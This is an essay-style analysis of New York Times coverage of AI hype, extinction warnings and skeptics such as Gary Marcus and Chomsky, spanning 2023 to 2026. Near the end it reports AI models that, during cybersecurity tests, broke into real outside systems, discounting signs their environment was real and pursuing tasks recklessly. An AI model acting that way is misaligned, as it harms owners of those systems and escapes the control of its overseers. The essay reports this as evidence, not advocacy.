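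Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch," but she thought in April that talk of extinction had become passé and that executives had moved on to warning about jobs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute applied the sales-pitch argument to Anthropic's decision that month not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. But a warning that helps a company's business can also be true. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them.

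By September, fear of AI looked like a poor way to sell it. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives," and members of Congress from both parties called for tighter rules or guardrails. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the labs as "in full panic" and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. But marketing can backfire, so this is weak evidence of what executives intended in 2023. Axios also said insiders are worth listening to whatever their motives, because they work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

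### Who gets quoted

Critics of AI coverage tend to cite studies that have little to do with the Times. CJR's article on ChatGPT coverage, from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, measured how much online and television news mentioned ChatGPT, but didn't count who was quoted. It quotes Subramaniam Vincent, a media ethics specialist, who said in an interview that coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say."

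Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cited better numbers in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). In a 2018 British study, nearly 60 percent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. But the study covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets, which a University of Cambridge talk announcement lists as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired. Nielsen also cited work on Canada, a comparison of Britain, China and India, and a review of 30 studies. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and it generally found coverage too friendly toward AI. It is much better evidence for the complaint that reporters take the industry's promises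 at face value than for a complaint about stories of doom.

Two later studies did include the Times. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI, 60 from the Times and the rest from The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Someone from a company or business appeared in 155 of the articles, and an activist in only eight. Of the articles that cited only people invested in the product under discussion, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that cited nobody invested in it. Among articles that relied only on invested sources, 38 percent of those in the Times still emphasized AI's costs, compared with 7 percent in the Journal.

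That study covers the year ending in June 2022, when few articles mentioned a threat to humanity. The extinction statement also doesn't fit the pattern, because the people with the most invested in AI were now describing its dangers.

The most relevant study is by Magalhães and Smit, and the University of Manchester summarizes it in *Less hype, more drama*. They examined AI coverage in the Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the Hinton interview and the May 30 report. They found less hype than critics usually allege, but also a habit of treating AI's impact as unavoidable, even when its direction was uncertain. Magalhães said that journalists who did this "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" and should have given more room to people who wanted to resist the technology.

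This seems a stronger criticism than the one about marketing, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. It fits the Hinton interview well, since Metz quoted Hinton consoling himself that "somebody else would have" done his work and reported his view that the companies' race might be impossible to stop. It fits the May 30 report less well, because Roose mentioned the March open letter calling for a six-month pause. But every remedy Roose described in any detail came from Altman and rested on the assumption that companies like OpenAI would go on building.

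### Did anyone look away from present harms?

Dozens of people asserted in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but few offered evidence. The editors of Nature made the claim in a June editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps that each need support. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which pull attention from current problems. Even if hype and investment did rise, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment also wouldn't necessarily make anyone care less about bias.

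The best test on readers is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

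The headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Only one result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group in that third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

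This is fairly strong evidence that an article like Roose's doesn't make its readers stop caring about discrimination. But people filling in rating scales can worry about everything at once, while an editor has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and agenda-setting. Buolamwini's criticism concerned these effects. She said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

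Events over the rest of 2023 give her claim little support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive." Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants that year to groups working on present harms, including DAIR and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for similar work. Google searches for Bender, Gebru and other critics held steady or rose during and after that spring's burst of extinction coverage, and several critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for most present harms did not clearly change, although those for copyright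 dipped.

None of these measures can show what would have happened without the extinction coverage. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing, so attention to present harms could have risen, but by less than it would have otherwise. The best example for the critics is the AI Safety Summit the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said they didn't mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international and national efforts could handle better.

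## Did the Times overstate what AI could do?

Several critics thought the Times exaggerated AI's abilities, which partly determine how seriously to take warnings about it. Gary Marcus, the most persistent of them, first objected to a column Roose published a week before the one about Sydney.

### The first Bing column

On February 8, 2023, after briefly trying the new Bing, Roose wrote in the Times that he felt a "sense of awe." He reported mistakes, including Bing's answer that a dollar would buy 100 eggs at 24 cents a dozen, which is twice the right number. But he warned against "fixating on the areas where these tools fall short," and reported that Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected the problems to be "ironed out over time."

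Marcus (2023), in *Oops! How Google bombed*, replied the same day that AI had a long history of impressive demonstrations that never became reliable products. He had heard similar reassurances about driverless cars in 2016, and they still made errors after seven years and roughly $100 billion. He expected Bing's errors to be fixed eventually too, but wanted to know whether that would take weeks or decades. He and Roose disagreed mainly about timing and about how far to trust two executives who were selling the product.

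Marcus also noticed that Google had demonstrated a similar chatbot with similar faults that week. Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value, while Microsoft's demonstration was received as a revolution. Neither company had let scientists test its product thoroughly, so the different reactions can't have been based on good evidence about quality.

After testers had seen Bing behave strangely, Marcus wrote in *Why is Bing so reckless?* that "the media failed us here." He singled out Roose's "initial report," complaining that Roose hadn't probed hard enough or consulted skeptics such as Marcus himself or the AI researchers Margaret Mitchell and Melanie Mitchell. But he later cited the conversation in Roose's Sydney column as evidence against Microsoft, telling Tech Policy Press that the company had put "a few band-aids" on the product instead of canceling it.

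Marcus was right that Roose's first column lacked hard testing, and Roose more or less agreed. Newser noted that Roose had declared Bing better than Google and then changed his mind about a week later. He changed it after two hours of harder testing.

### Unreliable and dangerous

In March 2023, Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that language models could be dangerous even though they had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI," meaning unreliable programs that companies deploy widely and connect to other software. He argued that the damage a program can do depends more on what it has access to than on how clever it is, just as an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

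That week Marcus also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He admitted that nobody could easily tell what counted as "more powerful," because OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he conceded that complaints about the letter's "hypey-ness" were legitimate but defended the proposed pause as a brief halt to one project with known risks. Other critics of AI hype opposed the letter. VentureBeat reported opponents' view that it fostered unhelpful alarm about hypothetical dangers.

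Marcus agreed with Bender that language models don't understand what they produce, and with Hinton that people should worry anyway. He wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton shared most of their concerns, although Hinton probably thought AGI was closer. They differed on extinction. Days after the extinction statement, Marcus told AFP that he wasn't very concerned about extinction for now "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

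These views are consistent, and they complicate the charge of hype. If Marcus is right, an article can exaggerate what a system can do while understating how dangerous it is, as the first Bing column arguably did.

### Skeptics in the Times

The Times also printed long attacks on chatbots that spring. On March 8, 2023, it ran *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay by Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts, both linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of AI at a technology company. They argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain. Someone who drops an apple can predict that it will fall. Explaining the fall means knowing that it would not have happened without gravity, which requires knowing what is and isn't possible.

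They thought language showed the same gap. In their view, children are born with a grammar that limits which languages they can learn, while a program learns possible and impossible languages equally well. They said such a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate," which means that he ate something or other. They don't report trying the sentence on ChatGPT, though it was free to use. The only test they describe is a conversation about the ethics of altering Mars to support human life, in which the program summarized both sides and took neither. They saw "something like the banality of evil" in this response, which is a strange conclusion because the program's makers had trained it to answer cautiously.

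In early May, the Times Magazine interviewed Marcus (Marchese, 2023, *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?*). Asked whether the public had been too credulous about ChatGPT, he said that some of his "friends at your newspaper" had been "a bit credulous" too. He also doubted that GPT-5 would revolutionize science, since GPT-4 couldn't "even play a decent game of chess." But though he was skeptical of AI's abilities, he seems to have exaggerated its effects when he said that unless someone acted, nobody would believe anything by the 2024 election.

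The Times can't fairly be accused of shutting skeptics out, and it was still publishing them in 2025. That year it ran an essay by Marcus himself and a newsletter, *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, in which Wallace-Wells (2025) suggested that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it. But readers of an awestruck column don't necessarily see a rebuttal published a month later, so running Chomsky in March doesn't answer Marcus's complaint that Roose should have called a skeptic in February.

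### The columnists and AGI

By 2025 the complaint had narrowed to the paper's best-known columnists. Max Read, a journalist who writes a technology newsletter, told CJR that April that the Times had been "a huge driver" of the latest wave of AI hype. He was referring to Roose and to Ezra Klein, who had said that people from AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive.

Roose (2025), in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We’re Not Ready*, wrote that AI had started to surpass humans in mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis. He expected one or more companies to claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He added that people would argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but that this mostly wouldn't matter, because humans would be losing their "monopoly on human-level intelligence" either way.

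Read objected most to the term "AGI." No agreed test exists for AGI, so readers can't tell whether a columnist means a machine that escapes human control or a program that answers office email. Read also cited a report by The Information that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors. OpenAI could leave its partnership with Microsoft once its board declared that it had reached AGI, so Read thought journalists who treated AGI as a real threshold were doing Altman a favor.

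This is a good criticism of Roose's forecast. A company can claim to have built AGI whenever it likes, so the forecast could come true without anything important happening. Roose gave no test for the part that mattered, his claim about the monopoly on intelligence. Marcus's criticism of Klein was milder. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, he agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came but thought Klein had announced its arrival "with too much certainty."

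Read conceded that chatbots had become much more reliable since 2022, and he found them useful for transcribing audio. But he wrote that there was evidence progress was slowing, and that insiders had been whispering about AGI for years and had little credibility left on timing. That was a reasonable inference from their record, but it predicted the next 18 months poorly.

### Marcus against Roose and Newton

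Marcus's most detailed attack on Roose came two weeks before the essay on powerful AI. It concerned an earlier essay about building apps by describing them to an AI program. Roose, who had never written code, had made an app that suggested lunches from a photograph of his fridge. He called the experience "mind-blowing."

Marcus (2025), in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, made four objections:

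- Code for turning fridge photographs into recipes was already public, so the program may have repeated what it had learned instead of solving a new problem.
- Getting a program 80 percent right is often easy, and the last 20 percent can take decades, as with driverless cars.
- Debugging and maintaining code is harder than writing it, and Roose had no experience of either.
- The Times had apparently let him publish without checking his ideas with experts, and the result read like "marketing for AI companies."

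The first objection is the most useful because a reporter could have acted on it by searching for similar apps and then asking the program for one that didn't exist yet. But Marcus only presumed that the program had learned from the code of similar apps, and didn't establish that it had copied anything.

Marcus had already fallen out with Casey Newton, Roose's co-host on Hard Fork. In December 2024, Newton published "The phony comforts of AI skepticism" in his own newsletter. He divided the debate into people who thought AI was "real and dangerous" and people who thought it was "fake and sucks," and complained that the second group was "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while practitioners kept improving them. He associated Marcus with the view that language models would soon collapse as the market for NFTs, a type of digital collectible, had. Newton conceded that Marcus didn't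 exactly say AI was fake, but thought his arguments helped people who did.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that he had told Newton by email that AGI would come, but not soon and not from language models alone. He accepted that society should prepare now, even if the chance that he was wrong about the pace was only 5 percent. He rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous," since a program with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda. He said that Newton had misdescribed him and that the two men wanted much the same thing from governments.

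They did disagree about the pace of progress. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, said that progress had been rapid until 2022 but that returns had since diminished. He pointed to a new Google model that scored 35.1 on one benchmark, up from its predecessor's 34.3, and to the chief executives of Microsoft and Google, who had both said that the field would probably need new breakthroughs. He also said that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment were unlikely to pay off.

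### What AI could do by late 2026

In the Sydney column, Roose wrote that Bing could talk about hacking but couldn't do it, and he worried that later systems might carry out dangerous acts themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

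Roose's worry was justified, but Sydney's messages about hacking were poor evidence for it. The 2026 models were doing an exercise that people had set them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents look more like what Marcus had warned about in 2023, an unreliable program with too much access to the outside world, than like a chatbot with a secret wish to be free. But Marcus was thinking largely of criminals misusing mediocre programs, and the 2026 models were far more capable than that.

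The skeptics have fared worse on mathematics. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Marcus had told the Times Magazine that systems that couldn't "even reliably do math problems" weren't going to reinvent materials science. He may still be right about materials science, but the reason he gave no longer holds.

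The claims by Chomsky and colleagues have held up less well. They wrote that such programs were incapable "of distinguishing the possible from the impossible," and that their predictions would "always be superficial and dubious." On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying very large grids of numbers. According to Andreas Maier's "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026), part of the proof shows that it is impossible for any method to beat a certain speed. Chomsky and colleagues could answer that a proof isn't the same as understanding. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners made a similar distinction, though they accepted that AI can solve major problems.

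Marcus can defend a narrower version of his claim about diminishing returns. He said that adding data and computing power would stop being enough, and companies have since added other methods, such as training models by trial and error to work through problems in steps. But anyone who read him in 2024 and expected several years of modest improvement would have been badly surprised.

The evidence on coding is more evenly split. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work, so Marcus was right that big projects would still need people who know what they are doing.

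AI models also still make simple errors. In "Humanity's First Exam" (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance, or ceiling, and hide its worst, or floor. Anyone who relies on these systems needs to know where the floor is, though Newton had mocked skeptics for staring at it.

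The argument over definitions that Roose predicted has also begun. After an essay in Nature claimed that AGI already existed, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, aren't the same as the flexibility AGI is supposed to have.

### Justified then, or true later?

A claim about AI can be false when someone makes it and true a year later. The statistics blog run by Andrew Gelman of Columbia University calls this *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026). A company says its program can do something it can't, a skeptic publishes an example of it failing, and the company's engineers improve the program until it succeeds. Gelman contrasts this with the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, whose promises never came true.

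One of the blog's examples shows how fast this can happen. OpenAI's o1 model was told that in a new kind of chess, the knight and bishop would swap both starting positions and moves. That changes only the pieces' names, but the model produced a long account of the game's new tactics. When the post appeared in January 2026, one reader commented that a newer OpenAI model had spotted the trick immediately. Another found that the quick version of Google's Gemini 3 still failed, and warned that models might since have found the answer online.

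Roose's awe on February 8, 2023, rested on a brief trial and the word of two executives with a stake in the product, and AI's successes in 2026 don't make that evidence any stronger. His 2025 statement that AI had begun to surpass humans in mathematics was true if he meant most people, but about 18 months premature if he meant mathematicians. His warning in the Sydney column was better than either claim because he said what the system couldn't yet do and presented the rest as a worry about the future.

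The skeptics should be judged the same way. Marcus had good reason in 2023 to say that chatbots' errors would be hard to remove, and they were. His remark about mathematics was fair to GPT-4, though it is now obsolete. Chomsky and his colleagues took a bigger risk by writing about what such programs could never do, based only on a theory of language and a three-month-old chatbot.
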